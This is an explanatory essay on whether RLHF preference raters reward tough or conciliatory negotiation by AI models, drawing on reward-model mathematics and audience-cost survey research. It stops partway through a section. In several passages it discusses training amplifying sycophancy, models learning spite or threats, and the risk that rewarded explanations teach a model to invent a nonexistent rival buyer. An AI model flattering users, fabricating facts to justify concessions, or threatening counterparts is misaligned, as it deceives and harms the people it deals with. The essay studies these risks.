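# Do human preference raters reward toughness over conciliation in AI negotiation behaviour?

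## How a rater's choice becomes a model's bargaining behaviour

Companies train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgements. A rater (a person whose judgements are used to train or evaluate a model) reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one chosen. The same models also draft offers for buyers and sellers, advise people in disputes and, in experiments, negotiate against each other. Raters may therefore be shaping how hard a model bargains even if nobody asked them about bargaining, but it is an open question whether their choices teach it to threaten, save face and refuse concessions.

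Suppose a seller lists a used phone at $200, a buyer offers $120, and the seller asks a model for a reply. The model drafts two. One is firm: "The price is $200. Other people are interested, so decide today." The other is conciliatory: "Thanks for the offer. $120 is too low for me, but I could do $170 if you collect it this week." A rater might pick the firm reply because it protects the price, or the conciliatory one because it keeps the buyer talking and is nicer to read.

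Toughness here means bargaining by high demands, threats, few concessions or refusal to settle. Conciliation means bargaining by concessions, apology, compromise or withdrawal of a demand. Face-saving means holding to a position mainly to avoid looking weak or inconsistent. It is harder to spot because it depends on the motive, and a tough seller and a face-saving one may refuse an offer in the same words. For example, a seller who refuses $190 because another buyer has offered $195 is being tough, while one who has no other buyer and refuses only because they called $200 final yesterday is saving face.

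The two replies about the phone differ in both price and politeness, which can vary separately. A negotiator can be hard in outcome, getting a better price or better terms for their own side, or hard in manner, using threats, bluntness and flat refusals, or both. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (Jeong, Minson and colleagues, 2019) held the opening offer fixed and changed only the wording. Posing as a buyer on Craigslist, the researchers offered 775 phone sellers 80% of the asking price, in either warm or tough language. The toughest wording was phrases like "I'm firm on that price" and a notice that the buyer would otherwise move on. About 31% of sellers in each group agreed to lower the price. Of those who agreed, sellers who received a tough message gave 75% of the discount requested, compared with 66% for those who received a warm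 one. In a laboratory sale of an antique sugar bowl, where every buyer opened at $250, tough buyers paid $347 on average and warm buyers paid $397.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has since faced accusations of fabricating data in other work. Her three co-authors each state on Many Co-Authors, a site that records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, that she did not collect the data for any of the four studies. One of them announced a full independent audit in 2023.

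So a harder manner can bring a harder outcome, though it is not the only way to get one. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a 2026 paper on training small models to bargain, describes models that learned to state firm limits in courteous language.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model to produce outputs that raters prefer in comparisons. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a model that can already write competent replies because the developer has trained it on a lot of text and then on examples of good answers.

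Raters then compare outputs. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes interfaces where raters mark their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Developers have often reduced that rating to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference for the firm reply counts as much as a strong one. The rating also compares only the replies shown, so a firm reply can win against a grovelling one even if the rater might have preferred a sensible compromise.

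A formula called the Bradley–Terry model links these choices to scores. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that raters prefer one output to the other. If *d* is the firm reply's score minus the conciliatory reply's score, then

P(firm reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores give 50%. Solving the formula for the gap gives *d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of raters who preferred the firm reply. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, rather than calculating the gap for each pair separately. The reward model can then score replies that no rater has seen.

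A reward model is useful because it generalises, but this can also cause trouble. It must extend a sparse sample to new replies, new prompts and new people, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A leaning it picks up from replies about second-hand phones might carry over to salary talks or a border dispute. Or it might attach to some other feature of the winning replies, such as length. When Jeong and colleagues asked people to write tough or warm offers, the tough messages averaged 38 words and the warm ones 53, and Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data. Raters who like longer answers would push a model towards conciliation even if they didn't care about conciliation.

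In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. To limit this shift, training subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's replies drift from those of the starting model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution. The trained model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(*r*/τ), where *r* is the reply's score and τ is the weight on the penalty. If only two replies are possible, training multiplies the odds of the firm one by e^(*d*/τ), where *d* is its score minus the other reply's score.

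### How a small majority grows

Because the score gap is divided by the penalty weight τ, a small τ can turn a narrow majority among raters into a much larger one in the model's replies. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the firm reply to the $120 offer, and the starting model gives that reply half the time. The score gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of the firm reply by 1.22, which raises its share to 55%, the same as its share of the votes. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the share rises to about 88%. The table repeats the calculation for other splits. All of these figures are illustrative.

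| Raters preferring the firm reply | Score gap | Firm share after training, weight 1 | Firm share after training, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

The calculation works the same way for firmness and conciliation. If the share of raters who prefer the firm reply falls from 55% to 45%, the trained model goes from nearly always being firm to nearly always offering $170. The result also depends on how the model behaved before training. A model that gave the firm reply 1% of the time would give it only about 7% of the time after the same training, with weight 0.1 and a 55% majority for firmness.

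Optimisation also acts on particular replies rather than on toughness as a whole. In another draft, the seller might threaten to post the buyer's phone number online. If 30% of raters prefer this threat to the conciliatory reply, optimising with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the conciliatory reply by about 0.0002. The threat almost disappears, while the firm reply becomes more likely. Raters who like a firm price could therefore train a model that holds its price and almost never makes threats, so it matters a great deal exactly what the raters saw.

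Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same formula to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They acknowledge that it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with extremely high scores can reverse the direction that the average gap predicts.

Their experiments do show a reward model's bias carrying over into a model's replies. They took questions in which the user had expressed a wrong belief, had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, agreement got the higher average score. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Where the reward model had scored agreement higher, sycophancy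 rose as the number of replies grew, and where it had scored correction higher, sycophancy fell. These tests did not involve bargaining, but they give some reason to expect firmer replies if a reward model favours firmness.

Collecting more votes averages out individual raters' random errors, but not a bias that most raters share. This would include any shared bias for or against firmness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this point to raters' working conditions. They argue that sustained strain may shift raters' judgments in the same direction compared with when they are rested. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no results yet.

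### Principal, counterpart and onlooker

The 55% was an assumption, and the true figure probably depends on the rater's role. A rater can judge as the principal (the person or organisation the negotiator acts for), as the counterpart (the party on the other side), or as an onlooker who is not a party to the negotiation.

Principals want good terms, which gives them a reason to favour toughness. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, pooled 34 studies of bargaining in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Hardline strategies led to better economic results, while softline strategies led to better social and emotional ones. The researchers had expected softline strategies to work where deadlock was likely and costly, but found that they did not.

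Raters, however, vote on what they believe will work, and they may be wrong. Jeong and colleagues showed people one warm and one tough opening message from the sugar bowl sale and paid them ten cents for each correct guess about which buyer had got the better deal. People chose the warm message 235 times and were right 33% of the time; they chose the tough one 197 times and were right 73% of the time. Always choosing the tough message would have given the right answer about 67% of the time. These people were predicting success, not saying which message they liked, but a rater who has to pick the more effective of two replies is making much the same guess. Even a rater who thinks only of the principal's money could therefore vote for conciliation.

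The evidence is mixed on whether counterparts would vote against toughness, even though it leaves them with a worse deal. *Anger Expression in Negotiation* reviews earlier research which found that displays of anger can win concessions but leave the other side less satisfied and less willing to deal with the same person again. Yet the sugar bowl sellers who faced tough buyers got about $50 less and reported no significant difference in enjoyment or satisfaction. The analysis included only 70 pairs, so it could have missed a modest resentment, but counterparts seem to mind anger more than plain firmness.

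Onlookers have no stake in the outcome, so they are free to judge a negotiator by fairness, competence or consistency. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses by making a public threat and then not carrying it out. If raters judge in the same way, they could mark down a model for dropping a threat even when dropping it was sensible.

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and applications also gather choices from their users. A paid worker who reads a stranger's bargaining transcript is an onlooker, unless instructed to imagine being the user. A user who chooses between two drafts of their own message is a principal. The counterpart gives feedback only in special cases, such as when a customer haggles with a shop's chatbot and then clicks thumbs-down. Developers also use other models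 to compare responses, and nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who wrote the prompts themselves produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do, because they reward answers that match their own beliefs. If the same holds in bargaining, a seller who feels insulted by a $120 offer, and says so in the prompt, may prefer the draft that sounds indignant too.

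Sycophancy could just as well make a model soft. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes that a model trained to be agreeable has an incentive to concede too early or to accept the counterpart's framing of the deal. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for the early concessions in its experiments, not as an established cause. Both predictions could hold for a single model that is agreeable to whoever is writing to it. Such a model would sound tough when drafting messages for an angry seller, but would sell the phone for too little when negotiating with the buyer directly.

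### The argument about spite

In its most general form, the worry extends beyond firmness to spite. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict and large-scale suffering involving AI, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite as wanting for its own sake to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Spite makes ruinous conflict more attractive because a spiteful agent values the other side's losses, which partly offset its own and make winning more rewarding. They describe several ways in which training could select for spite, such as contests that reward a system for its rank relative to others. Raters could also be a source, since a system that learns from human preferences or demonstrations may learn whatever spite they contain.

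People do show some spite, according to Macé and colleagues. The wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous, and it often does not look like a calculation about deterrence, since players in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again. Negotiators also tend to commit the fixed-pie error, overestimating how far one side's gain is the other's loss. And some people will accept heavy losses, and impose them on others, to protect their honour or status. Macé and colleagues do not count the fixed-pie error or concern for honour as spite in themselves, but they suggest that a model that learns from people with these traits could become more spiteful. In the phone sale, a rater who makes the fixed-pie error would see the $30 the seller gave up but miss the benefit of quick collection. A rater much concerned with honour might take $120 as an insult and want the reply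 to answer it.

The post makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment on raters. Its claims about behaviour and motives need separate evidence. Raters' choices show which replies they prefer, and so which behaviour training encourages. Spite is a motive, and a model can keep repeating that the price is $200 because such replies score well, without wanting to harm any buyer. Macé and colleagues are unsure how much early training shapes an advanced system's eventual goals. A finding that raters prefer tough replies would therefore support the claim about behaviour but not the claim about motives.

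They also don't want AI systems that never retaliate. They think some willingness to punish uncooperative behaviour or risk conflict is desirable, but hard to distinguish from spite. They would accept punishment meant to deter, but not punishment driven by a desire to see the offender suffer. The remedies they suggest include instructing human overseers and filtering feedback. They acknowledge that an AI known to be less spiteful might get worse offers from its rivals, though they expect the effect to be small. Ordinary firmness is desirable too. A model that accepted $120 from every buyer who pushed would be useless to the seller, so raters' preference for the firm reply is not by itself evidence that they are teaching the model something the seller would regret.

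## How publics judge leaders who threaten and back down

Since 2007 political scientists have run survey experiments on audience costs, which offer some of the clearest evidence on how onlookers judge someone who makes a threat and drops it. James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who back down incur these costs partly because their country loses "credibility, face, or honor" abroad. The prospect of incurring them also makes a threat believable, since the adversary can see that backing down would hurt the leader.

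If raters similarly penalised a model for making threats and backing down, it would not necessarily become tougher. It could avoid the penalty either by never threatening or by carrying out every threat. Which it learns depends on who the raters are and how much of the negotiation they see.

### The basic experiment

In Michael Tomz's 2007 experiment, which became a model for later studies, American adults read a short story, or vignette, in which one country invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president threatens to send troops, the invasion continues, and the president sends nobody. Tomz also varied how far the president had gone before stopping, from words alone to a limited use of force, along with details such as the invader's motive and military power. Both versions end without American intervention,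 so a difference in how people rate the president should come from the broken threat. The empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points. Of those who disapproved, 72% said it was because the president had said one thing and done another.

If people dislike inconsistency as such, they should also punish a leader who promises peace and then fights. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested this on 2,226 Americans recruited online. They kept Tomz's invasion story and added a president who says the country will stay out and then sends troops. In some versions, the president changes course because of new information about the national interest, and military experts agree.

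| What the president does | Share who approve |
|---|---|
| Promises to stay out, stays out | 51% |
| Threatens, then does nothing | 29% |
| Threatens, then does nothing because of new information | 65% |
| Threatens, then sends troops | 53% |
| Promises to stay out, then sends troops | 41% |
| Promises to stay out, then sends troops because of new information | 51% |

A president who threatened to fight and then stayed out scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out all along. A president who promised to stay out and then fought scored 12 points lower than one who threatened to fight and did. Respondents wanted leaders to do what they had said, and they penalized backing down more than escalating. If they had simply liked toughness, they would not have penalized the president who fought after promising to stay out. Raters with the same taste would mark down a seller's model that agrees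 to $170 and then demands $200, though perhaps less than one that calls $200 final and then takes $170.

Levy and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap. Respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that a president had learned something new if he intervened after promising not to than if he backed down from a threat. They may also have heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", whereas the threat named the exact event that would trigger action.

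In the third row, which matters most for conciliation, a president who dropped a threat for a good reason was more popular than one who never made one. Levendusky and Horowitz, who devised the new-information story in 2012, found a smaller advantage (39% approval against 33%) that was not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear whether publics reward a well-explained retreat, but in both experiments the explanation removed the penalty for backing down.

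### Two costs inside one penalty

Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that the basic comparison runs two things together. The president who backs down has broken a threat, but has also made one, and some people will have disliked the threat itself. Their experiment therefore had three conditions: the president stays out, threatens and then uses force, or threatens and backs down. With the average approval in each condition, two subtractions separate the costs:

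- belligerence cost = approval for threatening and using force − approval for staying out
- inconsistency cost = approval for backing down − approval for threatening and using force

These two costs add up to the ordinary audience cost, which is approval for backing down minus approval for staying out. On a seven-point approval scale, the belligerence cost was −0.56 and the inconsistency cost was −0.80, for a total of −1.36. About two-fifths of the apparent punishment for breaking one's word was therefore punishment for belligerence.

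The president in the middle condition both threatens and fights, so the first subtraction measures how the public judges the two together. Someone who would accept a threat but not a war therefore counts as punishing "belligerence".

The 2016 figures come from *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, a replication in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States with about 3,000 respondents in each country. The inconsistency cost appeared in every country, ranging from −0.20 in Israel to −1.96 in Nigeria, with an average of −0.85. The belligerence cost was not consistent across countries. Germans and Israelis punished belligerence by about half a point, Brazilians and Japanese were close to neutral, and Indians, Americans and Nigerians rewarded it, with a reward of 1.44 points in Nigeria. The average was a reward of 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero.

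The American result changed sign, from −0.56 in the original study to +0.38 in early 2023. The researchers tentatively suggest that the war in Ukraine may have made intervention more attractive in a story about a country invading its neighbour. If they are right, the news can change how much people favour belligerence within a few years, and the ratings a developer collects would partly depend on the year.

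Hawks and doves (people disposed to favour force, and people disposed to favour restraint) account for some of the variation. Kertzer and Brutger had found that doves punish belligerence and hawks reward it. The replication confirmed this with a hawkishness score, *h*, that runs from 1 to 5. Across all seven countries, the fitted lines are

belligerence effect = −0.80 + 0.34*h*

inconsistency effect = −0.15 − 0.24*h*

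The table gives them for three scores. Negative numbers are punishments, and each row is a point on a fitted line rather than an average for an actual group of people.

| Hawkishness score | Belligerence | Inconsistency | Total audience cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most dovish) | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.85 |
| 3 | +0.22 | −0.87 | −0.65 |
| 5 (most hawkish) | +0.90 | −1.35 | −0.45 |

Respondents switch from punishing a leader's belligerence to rewarding it at a hawkishness score of about 2.4, a little below the average of 2.9. The total penalty for an empty threat varies less with hawkishness than the separate reactions to the threat and the retreat do, and when the researchers tested directly whether hawkishness changes the total, they found no strong evidence that it does. Hawks and doves both disapprove of a leader for backing down, but doves also disapprove of the threat itself.

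The lines also imply that the most dovish and most hawkish respondents both ranked backing down last. The most dovish put staying out first and following through second, and the most hawkish reversed that order. So even the most dovish, on this estimate, would rather the president carried out a threat of war than dropped it without explanation.

Hawkishness does not fully explain these judgments, however. Israelis averaged 3.3 on the scale, for which the first equation predicts a reward of about 0.3 for belligerence, but they punished it by 0.55. The researchers think Israelis may have seen little national interest in a far-off dispute when their own country had security problems.

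*A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (Brutger and Kertzer, 2018) uses survey experiments and automated text analysis to study what people think harms their country's reputation. Hawks worried about inconsistency, while doves cared just as much about reputation but blamed belligerence and interventionism for damaging it. An instruction to "protect the client's reputation" might therefore push hawkish and dovish raters in opposite directions.

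### The historical objection

Some scholars doubt that real publics behave like survey respondents. Snyder and Borghard examined historical crises in 2011 and concluded that audience costs rarely matter. They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat, and they found that publics care about national honour largely regardless of whether a leader has made an explicit threat. Adversaries may also fail to notice audience costs. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced a blockade on television, which in theory should have shown the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that retreating would do Kennedy too much political damage. The evidence suggests that Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics.

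The usual reply is that the historical record is a biased sample. Leaders who expect severe punishment for a bluff won't bluff, and adversaries who believe a threat may give way before a crisis starts, so the record is missing the cases in which a public would have punished a leader most severely. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) make this argument in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, and also test whether people in the threatened country expect a leader to lose support at home for backing down. They asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that "Country A" wanted a US military base removed from a neighbouring country. In one version its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in the other the leader made no threat. Respondents expected the empty threat to lower the leader's approval at home by 28.6 percentage points. The expected drop was similar whether Country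 A was a democracy or a dictatorship.

This shows that ordinary people can work out the penalty for backing down when a researcher gives them the facts, but it doesn't show that Khrushchev worked it out, or that voters busy with jobs and other worries will remember a broken threat on election day.

But the historical objection is much weaker for AI training. A rater's position is more like a survey respondent's than a voter's, because a rater reads a short text and judges it straight away. The missing cases also matter less, since a developer can show raters as many failed bluffs as it likes.

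### What the vignettes mix together

Nomikos and Sambanis (2019) raise a more damaging objection in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, arguing that the vignettes fail to separate inconsistency and belligerence from incompetence, meaning a leader's failure to get the outcome the audience wanted or expected. A vignette that reports only that the president backed down leaves people to guess why. They may suppose that the president misjudged the enemy or never had a plan. Those guesses affect approval, and they differ between the president who backs down and the one who stays out, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the broken threat.

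In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, an account of the same research for a general audience, Nomikos (2019) puts the drop in approval from perceived incompetence at 28%, far larger than the drop from inconsistency. The researchers told respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When success looked likely, people thought less of a president who stayed out, which narrowed the approval gap between that president and one who backed down. So the measured audience cost depended on what people believed about the alternatives.

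Levy and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They asked respondents about the president's competence, the country's reputation and whether other countries would believe future American threats and promises. Worries about future credibility explained the largest share of the punishment, while judgements of competence had a smaller and less consistent role. But their new-information result fits either account, because a president who drops a threat after learning something has an excuse for the inconsistency and also looks competent. The dispute is unresolved. It matters for training because raters who dislike inconsistency will object to a dropped threat even when it leads to a good deal, while raters who care about competence may forgive it.

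Nomikos and Sambanis also ran a placebo test. If people punish empty threats because such threats hurt their own nation's reputation, Americans should not care when a foreign leader makes one. But Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down. The measured audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, mainly because respondents thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out than of American leaders who did.

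This counts against the theory of national reputation, but it makes the findings more relevant to raters. The placebo test suggests that people disapprove of backing down even when they have no stake in the outcome. Americans have no stake in a foreign leader's standing, and a paid rater likewise has none in the seller's phone. The test also suggests that people without a stake give less credit for staying out, which would weaken the reward for a model that never threatens.

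### Three transcripts

Suppose a model negotiates for the seller of the $200 phone, and the buyer has offered $120. Here are three ways it could go.

In transcript A (staying out), the model makes no threat. It offers $170 and the buyer accepts. In transcript B (following through), the model writes that the buyer must pay $200 by six o'clock or it will take the listing down. The buyer doesn't pay by then, and the model takes the listing down. In transcript C (backing down), the model makes the same threat and the buyer again misses the deadline, but the model then offers $170 and the buyer accepts. A and C end in the same sale, just as Tomz's two versions both ended without intervention.

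Suppose 100 raters, 60 doves and 40 hawks, judge the transcripts. Each group has the order of preference found at its end of the hawkishness scale and, for simplicity, always votes by it.

| Transcript | Threat | After the deadline | Result | Doves' order | Hawks' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No deadline | Sold for $170 | 1st | 2nd |
| B | $200 by six | Takes the listing down | No sale | 2nd | 1st |
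| C | $200 by six | Offers $170 | Sold for $170 | 3rd | 3rd |

If the raters compare whole transcripts, A and B each beat C by 100 votes to none, and A beats B by 60 to 40. Training on these votes would make the model less likely to bluff and, because doves are in the majority, less likely to threaten at all. If 60 of the raters were hawks instead, training would favour B. Strong optimisation could make the model follow either majority's preference almost every time. Comparing whole transcripts therefore lets raters reward a model for never threatening, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

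In the next case, the same 100 people see only the turn after the deadline. They read the earlier conversation, including the threat, and choose between a reply that takes the listing down and one that offers $170. They can't choose Transcript A, because the threat has already happened. All 100 prefer following through to backing down, so they all vote to take the listing down. The doves would have preferred no threat, but they can't express that in this vote. The votes train the model to carry out its threats but not to make fewer of them.

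The same raters, with the same preferences, can train a model to avoid threats or to stick to them. The second case is closer to the usual comparison of two replies to one prompt, and in that case raters also reward face-saving. The seller would be $170 better off in C than in B, and unless there is another buyer, taking the listing down mainly lets the model keep its word.

A developer could also collect votes one turn earlier, when the model chooses between the threat and the $170 offer. Doves could then vote against the threat. But raters wouldn't yet know whether the buyer will give in, so they would have to judge the threat by how it looks and how well they expect it to work.

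### When threats work, and when the model gives a reason

In a fourth transcript, D, the threat succeeds and the buyer pays $200 at half past five. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, measured presidential approval for every outcome of a standard crisis and found that it was highest when the foreign state conceded. Raters, including some who dislike threats, might therefore prefer D to A. If buyers often give in, ratings of whole transcripts would reward threats too.

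A penalty for backing down can lead to more confrontations. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimated each country's audience costs with a mathematical model of repeated disputes and found that raising a country's audience costs encourages it to start disputes. Its leaders and the opponent both know that the leaders will have to stand firm later, so the opponent is more likely to back down. A model trained to carry out every threat might gain the same advantage once its counterparts learned that it never bluffs. Single-turn ratings would then make threats more profitable even if no rater had voted for a threat. If the developer also trained the model on the prices it obtained, the model might learn to make more threats.

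Giving a reason counteracts this. In a version of C, the model might write, "The other buyer has dropped out, so I can do $170 after all." In Levy and colleagues' study, 65% of respondents approved of a president who backed down and gave a reason, compared with 29% for one who gave no reason and 53% for one who followed through. Raters who see only the turn after the deadline can reward conciliation if one of the two replies explains the change. But the respondents read a story in which the new information was true, while a rater usually can't check whether the other buyer existed. Rewarding such explanations in a chat could teach a model to invent buyers.

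Raters who care mainly about results might also depart from this pattern. They would see B as a failure, because the phone goes unsold, and C as a late recovery. If Nomikos and Sambanis are right that outcomes matter more than consistency, raters who read whole transcripts would prefer C to B. The effect would be weaker in the single-turn comparison, where raters must guess whether the buyer will accept $170.

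### From presidents to AI replies

All of this evidence comes from people judging heads of government. A threat to take down a listing is much milder than a threat of war, and some doves who punish a president for sending troops may not object to a firm deadline. The belligerence figures are therefore the least safe to apply to AI negotiation, especially since they change sign between countries. The inconsistency figures are safer to apply because people in all seven countries punished inconsistency, though the size of the penalty varied almost tenfold.

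Reputation also matters more to a country than to a person selling one phone. A country meets the same rivals again, so breaking a threat could weaken its later ones. The seller will probably never deal with this buyer again, and a rater who thinks about that may see no harm in dropping a deadline. A shop whose chatbot haggles with thousands of customers is more like a country, because customers can tell each other that the chatbot will go below its stated final price.

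The judgements also differ in form. Each respondent read about one president and gave one rating, and researchers compared averages between groups. A preference rater sees two replies side by side, which may make a contradiction easier to spot, or may draw attention to something else, such as which reply is politer. In the vignettes, Levy and colleagues described the retreat in neutral words, deliberately avoiding phrases like "backed down" and "stood firm", whereas a model's reply might be graceful or grovelling. None of the conditions included a negotiated compromise, which publics may judge quite differently from an abandoned threat.

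An experiment on raters could settle much of this. One group would compare transcripts A, B and C in full, and another would see only the two replies after the deadline. If the second group chose the reply that takes the listing down much more often than the first group preferred B to C, then showing raters shorter excerpts would itself be making the model tougher.

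## When people want their negotiator to compromise

When a leader drops a threat but also strikes a deal, the public can judge the deal as well as the broken threat. In *The Power of Compromise*, Brutger (2020) added a deal to the usual invasion story. The US president threatens to push out an invader and sends troops to the region, but they never fight. In one version, the invader continues the invasion and takes 20% of the contested territory. In another, either the president or the invader's leader proposes a settlement that all parties accept, and the invader again ends up with 20%.

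People preferred the settlement even though the president breaks the same threat and the invader gains the same land in both versions. The settlement raised the share who approved by 14.9 percentage points in an experiment with 604 Americans and by 14.4 points in another with 1,204. Part of the increase may be credit for ending the war. Only respondents in the larger experiment were told that the invader stopped its attack as part of the deal. Approval of the compromise was no higher in that experiment, so the phrase probably made little difference, but respondents could have guessed that an agreed settlement meant an end to the fighting.

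Brutger also asked how much the handling of the crisis would damage the president's reputation. In a statistical analysis, lower expected damage accounted for 58% of the compromise's advantage. Pride and anger accounted for 42% each, but Brutger analysed each factor separately, so the percentages overlap and can't be added. The analysis also can't rule out that people said the president's reputation was safe because they already liked the decision.

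These results suggest that the earlier forecast for the phone sale was too harsh. When the model lets its $200 deadline pass and then offers $170, it backs down, but it also proposes a deal that the buyer accepts. Taking the buyer's $120 after the deadline would be closer to a pure retreat. If raters see the $170 offer as a compromise, many of them may prefer it to taking the listing down, even when they see only that turn.

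Brutger adds a historical case that scholars often cite as an example of audience costs. In July 1911, during a dispute between France and Germany over Morocco, the British minister David Lloyd George warned in a speech that Britain would not stand aside and be humiliated. The London *Times* printed the whole speech and endorsed it, and public opinion turned fiercely nationalist. By September the government had softened its position. France got its protectorate in Morocco, Germany got land in the Congo, and the British public did not punish its leaders. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded that the leaders would have suffered politically if they had refused to soften their position.

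### The pull of an even split

In Brutger's story the invader has no right to the land, but Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, studied a dispute in which both sides had a plausible claim. They told 2,500 American adults that the United States and Russia were arguing over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. Some respondents read that the two countries had agreed to divide the area, with the American share varying from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Others read that the countries had fought a war, which cost each side about 1,500 lives and left the winner with the whole area.

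| US share of the territory under the settlement | Share who approve of the president |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 40% | 51% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 66% |

Approval peaked at an even split and fell when the president got more than half. Among Democrats, 91% approved of the even split, compared with an average of 73% for larger American shares. Republicans also approved of the even split slightly more (69.5% against 66.3%). That difference was not statistically significant, but Republicans gave no sign of wanting more than half. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, approval peaked when the adversary conceded, but the experiment offered no partial settlements.

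The same liking for fairness can make a leader refuse a deal. Approval jumps from 51% when a president gets a 40% share to 80% when the share is 50%. Suppose a president can accept 40% for certain or hold out for an even chance of half or nothing. Holding out brings 80% approval if it succeeds and 29% if it fails, an average of 54.5%. A president who cared only about approval would hold out, even though the average share would be only 25%.

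A model trained on raters with similar tastes could learn to take the same gamble. The midpoint between the seller's $200 and the buyer's $120 is $160. If raters strongly prefer a sale at $160 to one at $150, the model might refuse $150 and risk losing the buyer. It would look tough, even though the raters wanted an even split. A buyer could also easily exploit such a model by opening at $80, which would move the midpoint to $140.

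Gottfried and Trager deliberately made the rival claims to the Arctic ambiguous, and they warn that a fair split won't always be an even one. In the phone sale, the seller clearly owns the phone, so raters may take its usual second-hand price as fair. They might then back a seller who holds out for $190 if similar phones sell for that much.

The other side's stance also affected approval. Half the respondents read that the Russian leader wanted negotiations with international participation, and half that he had threatened to settle the matter "on the battlefield". The threat lowered approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half from 38.2% to 31.5%, and raised approval of a president who fought and won from 28% to 46%. Even the least popular settlement earned more approval than war after the moderate statement, but after the threat, a war with at least a 40% chance of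 victory was more popular than a settlement that gave the United States 20%. People who favour compromise with a moderate adversary may therefore prefer to fight one who threatens them.

### Hawks who make peace, and threats that cost the public money

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China. President Richard Nixon had long opposed communism, so Americans were unlikely to think him naive when he sought better relations with a communist government. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test this idea and found that hawkish leaders are in a better domestic position than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy.

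*The Power of Compromise* likewise concludes that Republican presidents have more room to compromise. It attributes this to liberals' greater support for compromise. Democrats rated the compromise higher than Republicans did, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.69 in another, though the larger gap was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A Republican president may therefore win over opponents who like compromise while keeping the support of loyal Republicans. The Republican advantage is less clear when compromise is compared with dropping the threat without a deal. In one experiment compromise helped a Democratic president slightly more than a Republican one (16.5 points against 13.4), and in the other it helped the Republican more (18.5 against 10.2).

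If a hawk's advantage applies to AI negotiators, raters might give a model that holds firm for several turns more credit for a later concession than they would give a model that was accommodating throughout. If they rate whole conversations, training could then reward the tough opening even though they liked only the concession.

People may even welcome a retreat without a deal if carrying out the threat would cost them money. In *Trade Rage*, Casler and Clark (2021) surveyed Americans in January and April 2019, during the trade war with China. They asked about a hypothetical president who left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them but backed down, or threatened to raise them and did. Respondents thought less of the president for making the threat and for carrying it out, but generally supported backing down. Casler and Clark attribute this to consumers' fear of paying for the tariffs.

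People may stop penalizing a negotiator for inconsistency when they would be worse off if it kept its word. The phone's owner would lose the sale if the negotiator carried out its threat, and so would be glad to see it back down. A paid rater has nothing to lose and might mark the negotiator down for doing so.

### Negotiators who expect their own side to want toughness

Surveys measure what people think of a negotiator, while laboratory studies of representatives mostly measure how negotiators behave when their constituents, the people they represent, watch or send them messages. Negotiators in these studies are often tough, but that alone doesn't show that constituents like toughness.

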